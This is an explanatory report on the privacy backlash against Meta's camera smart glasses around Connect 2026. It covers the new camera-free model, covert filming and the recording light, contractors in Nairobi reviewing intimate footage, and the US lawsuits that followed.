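# The privacy backlash against Meta's smart glasses and the company's image campaign at Connect 2026

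## What Meta launched in September 2026 and how the privacy criticism was reported

Meta's smart glasses look like ordinary spectacles or sunglasses, but the frame holds microphones, small speakers and, in most models, a camera. Wearers can take photos, film, listen to music, make phone calls, translate text or talk to an AI assistant without reaching for a phone. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley, and the two have sold millions of pairs. The camera has caused a privacy backlash because wearers can film people who have not agreed to it and may not notice. By September 2026, critics were calling the product "pervert glasses". On 23 September, at Connect, its annual developer conference, Meta launched a new range that included its first pair without a camera. The technology site Gizmodo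 saw the event as a campaign to repair the glasses' public image.

### From the first pair to Meta's own brand

Meta launched its first smart glasses in 2021. In September 2025 it began selling a second generation of its Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from $379, with longer battery life and sharper video. That year it also unveiled "display" glasses, which project images onto the lens. In 2026 Meta introduced a line for people who need prescription lenses, and said in the announcement that sales across its whole collection had more than tripled in a year. It then launched Meta Glasses, a cheaper line under its own name, as Adorno (2026) reported on 23 June 2026 in *Say Goodbye To Ray-Ban As Meta Launches Cheaper Standalone Smart Glasses*. These started at $299 and came in 26 styles, some from a collaboration with the celebrity Kylie Jenner.

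The June launch dropped the Ray-Ban name but did not end Meta's partnership with EssilorLuxottica, although some later coverage gave the impression that it had. A preview of Connect by the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), which Ayobami (2026) posted for the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard as *Meta to unveil new AI smart glasses amid privacy concerns*, mistakenly treats the Meta-branded glasses as separate from the partnership. Meta introduced them as a joint product with lens options that EssilorLuxottica developed, and *Smart Glasses Without Ray-Ban Branding* also names EssilorLuxottica as the partner for design and manufacturing. Meta's June announcement included one line on privacy in a list of features, between the camera and the battery, which promised easy settings for the wearer and "built-in safeguards" for people nearby.

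### The launches of 23 September

Connect ran for two days at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave the keynote on the first evening. Most of the prices and dates below come from *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a page on a virtual-reality enthusiasts' site that draws on Meta's own posts. Those for the Muse Charm and the hearing feature come from *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) report.

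| Product | What it is | Price | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Camera glasses | From $449 | 23 September 2026 |
| Meta Adventurer with plug-in case | Camera glasses | $249 | 23 October 2026 |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Glasses with microphones and speakers, no camera | From $349 | 13 October 2026 |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | The 2025 display glasses, in five more countries | CA$1,149, £749 or €899 | Canada and UK at once; France, Italy and Germany 13 October 2026 |
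| Hearing enhancement | Software that turns supported glasses into a hearing aid | $150, or a Meta One subscription | US, later in 2026 |
| Muse Charm | Handheld device for Meta's AI agent | None announced at the launch | December 2026 |
| Meta VR Glasses | Virtual-reality headset in the form of glasses | $1,299.99 | Spring 2027 |

Two celebrity editions of Meta Glasses, from $399, complete the list.

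The camera-free audio glasses drew most of the attention, but the cheapest new glasses at Connect had a camera. At $349, the audio glasses cost $100 less than the new Ray-Ban camera glasses, as Reuters noted in its launch report, but $100 more than the Meta Adventurer, which has a camera. The audio glasses did not replace any other model. AFP's launch report, published in Hürriyet Daily News as *Meta launches camera-free AI glasses amid privacy pushback*, lists them alongside dozens of new models that keep the photo and video function. Meta told the audience to expect more than 100 styles across its brands by the end of the year.

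The third-generation Ray-Ban Meta keeps the 12-megapixel camera, adds an hour of battery life, a set of six microphones and a new button, and starts at $70 more than its predecessor. Its privacy features seem to have changed little, as Tom's Guide credits it with the "same privacy controls" in the headline of *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses*. According to Kashif (2026), in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*, Meta also announced an update to older models that would make it harder to hide the recording light, a small white LED on the frame that shows people nearby when the wearer is taking a photo or video.

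Muse, the AI agent that Meta had released earlier that month, ran through the whole event. An agent, unlike a chatbot, carries out tasks: once a user has connected accounts for shopping, health or money, Muse can book appointments, sign up for services and make calls. Meta said that Muse would become the main way of using its glasses, and Zuckerberg called it the "centerpiece" of the company's vision. The Muse Charm puts the same agent into a gadget about the size of an AirPods case, with a touchscreen roughly 5 centimetres across and its own 5G connection. (Reuters at first called it the Meta Charm.)

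The argument about filming strangers in the street hardly applies to the VR glasses, which are for films, games and desk work. Meta (2026) advertises them as a cinema, a courtside seat and a workspace weighing 100 grams, but a cable connects them to a separate unit of roughly 300 grams that holds the battery and processor.

Zuckerberg told the audience that almost two billion people wear glasses and that most of those glasses would become AI glasses in the coming years. The privacy criticism affects that plan because a product used so widely needs the tolerance of people who never bought it.

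### How the press covered the launch

Criticism of the glasses had reached Meta's executives at least a year earlier. At Connect 2025, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, dismissed it, telling reporters that "social norms" would form around the use of smart glasses. On 10 July 2026, Bell (2026) reported in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, an article for the technology site Engadget, that online hostility was affecting how owners wore their glasses and whether they wore them at all. The article appeared more than ten weeks before the keynote, so the reporters who came to Menlo Park already had a privacy story before they saw any new products.

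The day before the event, Reuters wrote that privacy fears around the world could slow the adoption of AI devices in general, and that the backlash had been strongest against Meta's Ray-Bans. The article, which ran in Canada as BNN Bloomberg's *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), drew on interviews with nearly a dozen technology executives, analysts and legal experts. It described a problem that any maker of such devices faces, which is that the always-on cameras and microphones that make a wearable useful may also keep people from accepting it. The risk Reuters described was to future demand; Meta had reported steeply rising sales earlier in 2026.

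AFP made privacy central to both its reports. The preview gave the critics' nickname a subheading. The launch report's first sentence mentioned both the new wearables and worldwide concern about privacy and "the filming of women and girls without their consent". Further down, it linked the audio glasses to growing questions about privacy violations from tiny cameras on glasses and other wearables. The launch report is short and contains no example of non-consensual filming, no count of cases and no named critic.

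Reuters led its launch report with the Muse Charm, which had surprised the press. The version in The Straits Times, *Meta launches AI gadget Charm as race for post-smartphone hardware heats up* (2026), covers privacy after the gadget, but at more length than AFP did. Jitesh Ubrani of the market research firm IDC told Reuters that Meta was addressing some of the privacy issues, but that people could still misuse audio or record it without permission. "This is all about consent," he said. Reuters also reported Meta's statements that privacy was not the only reason for leaving out the camera, that there was a market for glasses without one, and that audio had been its most popular feature "since day one".

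That last claim seems slightly at odds with Meta's earlier publicity. When Meta launched the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta in 2025, its list of what people loved about the glasses began with the hands-free camera and ended with the audio player. The order of a list doesn't measure use, and Meta may well be right about audio. Still, Reuters also counted photos and video among the most popular features of smart glasses, and thought that losing the camera might reduce demand.

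The AP article by Huamani and Ortutay instead opened with Zuckerberg's optimism about AI, at a time when rival companies were calling for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced systems. "We are optimists because we believe in people," Zuckerberg said, and argued that the safe course was to distribute the technology widely. The article mentioned privacy in only one clause, in the passage on the audio glasses, which said that video recording had raised concerns because some users had recorded people without permission. *Meta Connect 2026*, published by an enthusiasts' site, treated the VR glasses as the main news of the night.

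The technology press wrote mostly about the camera-free pair and presented it as an answer to critics. *Meta announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera* (Campbell, 2026) described the pair, in the summary under its headline, as one way to avoid the issue of surreptitious recording. Kashif's headline gave combating privacy concerns as the purpose of the release. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, used a harsher headline, *Meta doubles down on AR glasses amid privacy storm* (2026). This coverage attributes a motive to Meta that the company had only partly accepted. The timing makes that a reasonable inference, but its appearance in many outlets on the same day does not make it more certain.

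Counting headlines would also overstate how much independent reporting there was. A search for coverage of the launch turns up privacy warnings from four continents, but the newspapers and broadcasters that ran these stories in Nigeria, Turkey, Canada and Singapore were largely republishing AFP and Reuters reports.

### The name "pervert glasses"

The nickname "pervert glasses" was in use before Connect. On 17 September, Tech Times UK published *Meta's Answer to 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash Is Camera-Free Smart Glasses* (2026), about the audio glasses, which were then still a rumour under the code name Luna. The headline puts the nickname in quotation marks without explaining it, which suggests that the site expected readers to know it already. The nickname is therefore probably older than the article, but it is unclear who coined it.

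AFP gave the nickname a much wider audience six days later. Both of its reports attribute the phrase to "critics", and the launch report applies it to cameras on other wearables as well as on glasses. Journalists then used it in their own headlines. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag*, went further than AFP and said Meta made the new product to escape the nickname. By then the trade press was using the nickname to explain Meta's decisions, whether or not it had influenced them.

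The label "pervert" covers only part of the criticism. Calling wearers perverts implies that they film strangers for sexual reasons, which fits AFP's concern about women and girls. The label doesn't cover how Meta handles recordings, and an owner who never secretly films anyone may still have good reason to worry about that.

### Three different complaints

Reuters reported on 22 September that courts were weighing privacy lawsuits, users feared covert recordings, and critics warned of a future in which AI eyewear is everywhere and people can no longer expect to be anonymous or to be asked for consent. These complaints come from different people and rest on different kinds of evidence.

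Covert recording harms bystanders, the people recorded without their consent. Those with the most to fear usually don't own the glasses, although Reuters wrote of "users" fearing covert recording. Bystanders have accepted no terms and have no settings to adjust. Their only warning is the recording light, which helps only if it works and they know what it means. *Meta expected to unveil smart glasses without camera as privacy concerns grow* (2026), from the Pakistani broadcaster Geo News, described the concern as being about devices that can record people without their knowledge. Several UK venues, including Wetherspoon, one of the country's biggest pub chains, had stopped relying on the light and restricted the glasses by the time of the launch.

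Wearers, who bought the glasses and accepted Meta's terms, have a different complaint. They worry about where their recordings go afterwards, and in particular whether paid workers view them to improve Meta's AI. The lawsuits over footage fall under this complaint. It can overlap with the complaint from passers-by, since a video that a worker views will often show someone other than the wearer, but only the wearer has a contract with Meta to point to.

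Some of the fear is about what the glasses might do in the future. The two possibilities raised most often are facial recognition, which would let a wearer learn a stranger's name by looking at them, and recording continuously rather than on command. The evidence comes from reported prototypes and Meta's statements about its plans, so it is weaker than evidence about products on sale. The fear still has a basis, because glasses get new functions through software updates, and a pair bought today may be able to do more next year.

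Judging Meta's responses requires keeping the complaints separate, because fixing one can leave the others unresolved. A recording light that is harder to cover helps bystanders know whether they are being filmed, but it does not limit who watches the video afterwards. Tighter security on Meta's servers may reassure the owner of the glasses, but bystanders still have not agreed to be recorded.

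## Covert filming of bystanders and the recording light

Wearers of Meta's camera glasses start recording by pressing a button on the arm of the frame or by saying "Hey Meta, take a photo" or "take a video". A recording light on the front then blinks. People nearby may overhear the command, but pressing the button can look like adjusting the glasses, and once recording has started, the light is the only sign that the camera is on. The complaint about covert filming therefore depends largely on how much warning the light gives.

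### The July 2026 update

Meta has fitted a recording light to its glasses since the first model in 2021. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026), an article for the German newsroom Correctiv, reports that Ireland's data protection authority criticised that first version and that Meta made changes, including a larger LED. The glasses also disable the camera if something covers the light.

That defence did not stop people from filming with the light disabled. Owners have been disabling their lights for years, as Cole (2026) notes in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*, and some people have offered to do it for others. In early July 2026 Meta announced an update to address this. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, the camera on the second-generation glasses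 will shut off if the device detects that someone has tampered with or destroyed the LED. Meta also said it was removing Facebook Marketplace listings from people who offered to disable the light, and that it might ban their accounts or take legal action against them.

Both measures have limits. Fortune mentions the protection only for the second-generation glasses. Kashif reported that Meta announced an update to older models at Connect, and this may extend the protection to the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which date from 2023. Removing the Marketplace listings makes the sellers harder to find, but they can still advertise elsewhere. Fortune's account of what the glasses can detect relies on a Meta blog post, not an outside test.

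Mark McCreary, a lawyer at the firm Fox Rothschild, told Fortune that the safeguard was a positive move, but he thought it fit poorly with reports from the same week about prototypes that may record without the light. In August, eSafety's *Smart glasses and online safety* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator, called on manufacturers to block recording whenever someone tampers with the light. Meta had announced much the same safeguard a month earlier.

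The update counters tampering with the light, but wearers may be able to film strangers covertly without tampering if the strangers don't notice the light.

### Reported cases

In October 2025, the technology site 404 Media published an investigation into men who wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses into massage parlours across the United States and solicited the workers for sex. Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers posted the videos, which drew millions of views, according to Cole's later summary. Two US senators cited the investigation in a letter to Meta a year afterwards.

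In January 2026, the BBC reported that a man had filmed a woman with the glasses and posted the video online. Her phone number appeared with the video, and strangers "bombarded" her with calls for weeks. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, which cites the BBC's report, one caller asked her whether she knew how stupid she was, and men came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details.

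In August 2026, another woman spoke publicly about being secretly filmed. "I had no say," she said in CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*.

The German broadcaster SWR documented two similar cases, in which men had apparently filmed one woman in secret beside the Alster lake in Hamburg and another at the Oktoberfest in Munich. Jungle World, a German weekly, describes a video of this kind in which an off-camera man talks to a woman. When she tells him that she has a boyfriend, he asks whether she wants a better one. She had not noticed that he was filming, and the clip later appeared on social media.

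eSafety lists other kinds of video that creators make with smart glasses. In "joybait", they film themselves being kind to strangers who do not know about the camera. Prank videos often involve harassing service workers. The regulator also cites cases in which the person filming demanded money to take a video down. It warns that people could use the glasses to make intimate recordings in private settings, but presents this mainly as something the technology allows and gives no count of cases.

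None of these reports shows how common covert filming is. Journalists look for serious cases, and people who never find out that a stranger filmed them can't report it. Surveys of owners give a rough idea. In a 2024 study of Australian adults cited by eSafety, 17% of smart-glasses owners admitted to breaking the rules, for instance by filming people without their consent or filming where recording is banned. The figure covers smart glasses in general, and the true share is probably higher because the study relies on owners' admissions.

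The website security.org asked 103 smart glasses owners how often they tell people nearby that they are recording in public. Only 4% of this small sample, about four people, said always, and nearly a quarter said never, according to *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). Not announcing a recording is much less serious than hiding one, since tourists who film a busy square don't tell everyone in it. Still, the answers suggest that bystanders can't rely on wearers to warn them and have to depend on the recording light.

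### The study of pickup-artist videos

The most systematic evidence on covert filming comes from *Harm Through the '#RizzCam'*, a preprint published in August 2026 by Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney. They studied pickup artists, men who perform and teach techniques for approaching women. ("Rizz" is slang for charm.) The researchers searched Instagram for hashtags and keywords common in that community and collected 350 public videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. They included only videos that showed a man approaching a woman in a public or semi-public place without any sign that she had invited the approach. They call this kind of filming "ambient capture" because the recording is part of an ordinary social encounter.

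The University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) reports that the men wanted women's phone numbers or Instagram handles, and then showed their followers how they had got them. Some filmed women at work, at the gym or on the beach in swimwear. Milica Stilinovic, a researcher on the project, explained that asking for a handle seems less pushy than asking for a number, but anyone who sees the video can use the handle to look for the woman's name and location.

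The main results were:

- In a subset of covert videos shot from the wearer's point of view, the researchers classed around 60% of the interactions as potential harassment. Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to get away.
- In around 43% of the videos analysed, women faced abusive comments online, and some comments revealed personal details.
- The more covert the filming, the more severe the harassment tended to be.
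- Comments were open on 93.3% of the posts.

The researchers searched for pickup content, so the 60% does not measure how often wearers in general harass people, and it applies only to the covert subset. They also kept videos that looked staged or scripted, because intent is hard to judge and such videos may still make the behaviour seem normal. That is a fair choice for a study of what circulates on Instagram, but some of the women may have been performers. The figure for open comments may also come from a smaller group, because no whole number of videos out of 350 gives 93.3% (326 would be 93.1% and 327 would be 93.4%).

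The link between covert filming and more severe behavior is hard to interpret. Hiding the camera may embolden men, because a woman who doesn't know she is being filmed can't object. Men who already intend to ignore a refusal may also prefer to hide the camera. Finished videos can't show whether one or both of these explanations are true, but in either case, glasses that make covert filming easy suit the men who behave worst.

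Meta owns Instagram as well as the glasses, so it has some control over what happens after the encounter. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in July 2026 that the platform would take down videos that harass people, and he specifically mentioned pickup videos. Almost a month later, 404 Media's reporter easily found pages of them. The University of Sydney researchers say moderation is difficult partly because the videos look like ordinary conversations and contain none of the nudity, threats or explicit abuse that moderation systems mainly screen for.

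Egliston told 404 Media that he and several colleagues had called the safeguards insufficient in 2021, when the first glasses appeared, because Meta was relying on a light and on users behaving well. This earlier criticism might make a reader more cautious about the team's judgement of what counts as harassment. It also means Meta had heard the objection well before the videos in the study existed.

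### Whether people can see the light

Two German authorities examined the light in the summer of 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. The Federal Network Agency enforces a German ban on devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for secret recording, so it had to decide whether people can tell when the glasses are filming. It inspected several Ray-Ban Meta models from different distances and in different lighting. The agency told Correctiv for Nicolaus's August article that a bystander could clearly recognise a recording from up to five metres away.

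The Hamburg data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta's services in Germany, disagreed. It published its findings on 10 September, and Nicolaus (2026) summarises them in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*. The authority found that the light was hard to recognise in many settings, especially outdoors and in sunshine. Only people close to the wearer and looking at the glasses almost head-on could regularly tell that the camera was recording.

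Both results are difficult to check. The Federal Network Agency refused to show Correctiv its records and had no plans to publish them. Hamburg published a report, but it is unclear about which distances and angles the testers used. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes more of Hamburg's laboratory work, in which investigators took apart a first-generation Wayfarer and intercepted traffic from its app. Nicolaus also reports results for the second generation.

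The two findings may be compatible. An inspector watching for the light on a pair of glasses could well see it from five metres, but a woman walking past a man in the sun has no reason to study his glasses and may see them only from the side. The Hamburg result is closer to the situation bystanders complain about. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said he could follow the agency's decision in the abstract but could also have imagined a different one.

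In August, Thomas Schwenke, a German data protection lawyer, posted a video of himself recording with the glasses and argued that the light was not a sufficiently transparent warning. Many viewers agreed, and one viewer's comment that the light was sometimes invisible even to someone looking for it received almost 2,000 likes. This is weak evidence of how visible the light is, since it may look different in a compressed online video than it does in person.

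Hamburg also found that the light gives little or no warning when wearers ask the AI assistant about what is in front of them, for example to translate a menu or identify a building. The assistant needs the camera to answer, but the light shone only weakly on the first-generation Wayfarer and stayed off on the second. The newer glasses therefore gave bystanders less warning than the older ones, even without tampering. Asking about a menu is much less intrusive than filming a pickup video, but a person at the next table may be in the picture and would have no way of knowing.

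### Whether people know what the light means

HateAid, a German non-profit that supports victims of online abuse, surveyed adults and found that 61% did not correctly recognise the LED as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*).

If 100 adults like those in the survey all saw a small white light working on the glasses, about 39 would understand that the glasses were recording, and the other 61 would not know what the light was for. In practice, fewer than 39 would get the warning, because sunlight, distance or a bad angle would keep some of those 39 people from seeing the light.

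The people who don't understand the light and those who don't recognise the glasses are probably many of the same people, since someone who has never heard of smart glasses is likely to fail both tests. The share who miss both signs therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the two percentages. If 39 people in 100 understand the light and 35 can recognise the glasses, anywhere from zero to 35 could do both. Recognising the glasses, unlike recognising the light, lets people be careful before a recording starts, or ask the wearer about it.

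Soares gives the percentages without the sample size, question wording or any images HateAid used, all of which could change the result substantially. For example, a close-up of a lit LED would be an easier test than a photograph of a face across a street. HateAid also has a stake in the result because it filed a criminal complaint over the glasses and wants Germany to ban their sale.

In an American survey that asked a different question, only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses in public (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). This result is consistent with HateAid's general finding that many people would miss the warning. HateAid's exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but the general finding seems likely to be right.

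More people may come to recognize the light as the glasses spread, just as most people learned what a raised phone means without anyone teaching them. But even bystanders who understand the signal have only a limited remedy. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that people have to know about the recording, then walk up to the wearer and ask for its deletion. Approaching the wearer is a lot to ask of a woman whom that stranger has just followed down the street.

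### Meta's comparison with phones

Meta's most general reply to the criticism is that other cameras can film people too. A company spokesperson told Politico that the glasses had privacy protections "that exceed what any smartphone can offer". That is a reasonable claim if the devices are compared feature by feature. Phones generally have no outward-facing light that comes on when someone starts filming, and so no safeguard that blocks recording when the light is covered. People were also filming strangers without consent long before Meta sold glasses, and eSafety acknowledges that smartphones had already made the problem worse.

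The comparison leaves out the way people hold a phone. Someone filming with a phone normally has to take it out, raise it and point it, while someone wearing camera glasses only has to look. Almost everyone understands the phone gesture, whereas most adults, on HateAid's figures, do not understand the recording light. A fair comparison would measure how often bystanders realise they are being filmed, which probably happens more often with phones even though they have no light.

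People can also film secretly with a phone, by holding it low while pretending to read a message or by leaving it recording on a table, but this takes some effort and usually produces a worse picture. Someone filming with glasses appears to be just talking to the other person, and the glasses record from eye level with that person's face in the middle of the picture. The pickup videos depend on this, because a stranger would respond very differently to a man who held up a phone while asking for her number.

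*Smart glasses*, the advice to wearers from Sweden's data protection authority (IMY), comes close to this view. It says that the same rules apply to filming with glasses as with a phone, but that glasses make filming much easier. Meta can therefore be right that the glasses do not create a new kind of offence, even though they make an existing one easier to commit, as its critics say.

The lack of a clear signal also hurts honest wearers. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on privacy tensions between wearers and bystanders, describes how subtle gestures and voice commands lead bystanders to assume that the glasses are always recording. Bystanders have some reason to assume this, since they can't tell when the camera is off, but the wearer may be using the glasses as ordinary spectacles and not know that anyone objects.

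### Sounds, labels and blurred faces

In the July announcement, Meta defended the blinking LED as an appropriate warning and argued that a shutter sound loud enough for bystanders to hear would not be practical, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. An expert in RMIT's *The dark side of smartglasses and public surveillance* notes that early camera phones had a shutter sound that users could not turn off, and suggests that regulators could enforce something similar.

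Meta's objection is stronger for video than for photos. A click marks the moment a photo is taken, but a video may last several minutes, and someone who walks into view halfway through would have missed a sound at the start. A repeating sound would reach them, but it would also end up in the recording and annoy the wearer. Still, a single sound would have helped in many of the reported cases, where the wearer was standing within a few steps of one woman. eSafety asks for both visual and audio signals when a livestream begins, so at least one regulator thinks sound is workable for some uses.

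HateAid's *Big Brother is watching*, the press release about its complaint, proposes making the glasses easier to identify, for example by marking the cameras in a particular colour. This would address the 65% more directly than a brighter light would, but some disabled wearers value glasses that look ordinary. Blind people use smart glasses to get descriptions of what is in front of them, and eSafety notes that an accessibility device that looks like ordinary eyewear can spare its owner stigma. The regulator doesn't think this conflicts with safety in principle. Still, a coloured camera would make these wearers more conspicuous, though they did nothing to cause the problem.

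eSafety also suggests that companies automatically blur the faces of people who have not given informed consent. Unlike a light, a sound or a label, this would protect bystanders who never notice the glasses. It would make most pickup videos worthless to the men who post them. The difficulty is working out who has agreed. If the glasses blurred everyone by default, they would spoil a parent's film of a birthday party, and letting the wearer switch the blurring off would return the decision to the person whom bystanders have reason to distrust.

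## Footage seen by human reviewers, and Meta's Private Processing

A bystander who notices the recording light still can't tell where the picture will go, and the wearer often doesn't know either. The picture may stay on the wearer's phone, or it may go to Meta's servers, where an AI model uses it to answer a question and a paid worker may look at it later. This depends mostly on whether the wearer used the AI assistant.

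### The path of one request

A wearer looking at an old building can ask, "Hey Meta, what am I looking at?" They can also start a request by pressing and holding the touchpad on the frame, if they have chosen that option in the app. The camera then takes a picture, and the Hamburg authority found that the recording light sometimes gives little or no warning of this.

The glasses are too small for the hardware a large AI model needs, so the picture and the wearer's spoken question go through a phone app to Meta's servers, where Meta transcribes the speech. It also collects related details, such as the version of the glasses and the length of the audio. A model answers based on the picture and the question, and the wearer hears the answer through the speakers.

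Meta stores audio recordings and transcripts by default and uses them to improve its products, including its speech technology, according to its voice data notice, *AI GLASSES LEGAL*. It may keep the audio for up to a year, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Hong (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Feeding the beast’*, that the company may also review what people send to the assistant, and added that this "works the same way as many other companies".

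If the wearer takes a photo with the button and doesn't ask Meta AI about it, the photo goes to the wearer's phone. A Meta spokesperson said in 2025 that photos and videos stay there and that Meta does not automatically train AI on them unless the wearer shares them with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product.

The rule is clear, but it protects wearers less than they might expect, because asking the assistant about a view shares that view with Meta AI. The comparison with other companies is also incomplete, since someone who uploads a photo to a chatbot has usually looked at it first, while a wearer who asks about a building sends whatever is in the camera's view at that moment.

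### What the wearer can switch off

On 29 April 2025 Meta emailed owners of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to tell them that AI features, including "Meta AI with camera", would now be on by default. PetaPixel reported that Meta would also store voice recordings by default and that owners could no longer opt out. Owners can still delete recordings through Meta's app, which lets them manage photos, videos and voice interactions, but Meta may already have used a recording by then.

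For pictures, Meta moved in the other direction at Connect 2026, announcing that it would stop training AI on "visual data" from a wearer's glasses if the wearer opted out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026), a guide published two days after the keynote, adds that the setting also affects whether workers can review photos and videos from the glasses. This is probably Meta's most direct answer yet to wearers who object to strangers seeing their footage.

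The wearer still has to change the setting. Someone who never hears about it, or who assumes that glasses advertised as private already work this way, stays in the training programme. An opt-in would have protected these people without any action on their part, but it would have given Meta much less footage.

The control over what Meta calls Additional Data is also narrower than it sounds. Meta divides the device information it collects from the glasses into Essential Data, which it uses automatically to keep them working and secure, and Additional Data, which wearers can let it use to improve products and personalise their experience. Meta's general privacy policy covers information from the companion app instead. A request to the assistant produces a picture, a voice recording and device data, so a wearer has to read several documents to learn what happens to all of it, and declining to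 share Additional Data may not affect the picture at all.

### What workers in Nairobi described

The complaint about human review became widely known through an investigation by the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten. On 27 February 2026 they published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya, carried out the investigation with Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom.

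Sama's workers did data annotation for Meta, labelling and describing objects in images and videos so that an AI model could learn to recognise them. Much of the material was ordinary, but several workers told the reporters about clips of people using the bathroom, undressing or having sex. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said. Workers also saw bank cards, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

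Some of the people in the clips were probably unaware of the camera. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted a worker who had seen people undressing or going to the toilet: "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data* quoted the investigation's reporters, who wrote that the clips seemed to come straight from Western homes and that the workers found it uncomfortable to go to work. Fortune listed the models involved as the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, the display glasses and the Oakley Meta HSTN.

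The worker is guessing at what the wearers were thinking, but if only material that wearers share can reach a reviewer, it is odd that the clips included bathroom visits, which few people would want to ask an assistant about. Some wearers might have triggered the assistant by accident, or started using it with the camera and forgotten that it was on. Others may have deliberately recorded a video and shared it without thinking that a person might watch. In each case, Meta could have followed its rule and the wearer would still be shocked that a reviewer had seen the footage.

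Reports also differ on how much choice wearers had. Fortune wrote that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Decoder wrote that users could not turn the processing off. Both could be partly right if wearers could decline some optional data sharing but couldn't use the assistant without letting Meta process what they sent. Meta announced an opt-out for visual data in September, which suggests wearers had no equally simple way to refuse in February.

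Meta's spokesperson told Hong that the company takes steps to filter the data "to help remove identifying information and to protect people's privacy". Plaintiffs in the US allege that some workers nevertheless saw identifiable faces. Blurring every face would solve only part of the problem, because a video of someone undressing is intimate even if the viewer can't identify the person, and workers could still read the details on a bank card. To prevent what the workers described, Meta would have to filter out intimate scenes as well as identifying information.

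The workers' accounts are good evidence that such clips reached reviewers, because several people described similar material and Meta accepts that it reviews what users send to its AI. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happened. A worker who handles hundreds of dull clips remembers the disturbing one, and interviews can't show what share of the footage was intimate.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to a BBC report cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The decision affected 1,108 workers, who got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*. The Next Web treats the job losses as a consequence of speaking to the press. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove it. The figure of 1,108 also does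 not show how many people had watched footage from the glasses.

Human review continued after the contract ended, though these workers no longer did it. In September, Meta's spokesperson was still defending the practice, and the company introduced the setting that affects it. A change of contractor makes little difference to wearers unless the new one sees different material or handles it under stricter rules.

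### The US lawsuits

The Swedish investigation led to lawsuits in the United States. Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued on 4 March 2026, five days after it appeared, according to Gendron (2026), in *Meta AI glasses lawsuit alleges private footage secretly sent to overseas workers*. Peter Canady filed a separate proposed class action a week later, covered in Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing* (2026). All three plaintiffs filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California against Meta and Luxottica of America, part of EssilorLuxottica.

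In one complaint, Bartone and Canu accuse the companies of deceiving buyers with slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", which they argue gave buyers a false sense of control. This claim depends on what Meta promised and how a reasonable buyer would have understood it. Canady's complaint relies on federal and state wiretapping laws, which restrict the interception of private communications. For that claim, it matters more whether the wearer agreed to let contractors see the videos, and Meta's terms are likely to be central to its defence.

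On 31 August the plaintiffs in the March lawsuit over the slogans amended their complaint to add people who never bought or wore the glasses. The plaintiffs argue that agreeing to be filmed is different from agreeing to what happens afterwards. A bystander who sees the recording light might not mind being in a friend's video, but the plaintiffs say that person cannot have consented to Meta storing the footage and workers overseas inspecting it, because Meta never told bystanders about either.

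This seems to be the strongest part of the bystanders' case, because they never accepted Meta's terms and Meta can't cite those terms against them. Other parts may be harder to prove. A bystander has to show that the glasses captured them while the AI was in use, and people who didn't notice the camera will rarely know that. Even someone who did notice can't tell whether the picture went to Meta or stayed on a phone.

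Reports of further lawsuits followed in September. On 18 September the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 70 people were suing Meta over intimate or sensitive footage that reviewers abroad could see. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as users of the glasses, while The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) describes some as buyers and others as people the glasses recorded. On 24 September, Sellers (2026), in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land*, described a 230-page complaint that combines wiretap and product-defect claims. This combination interests insurers because they are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI.

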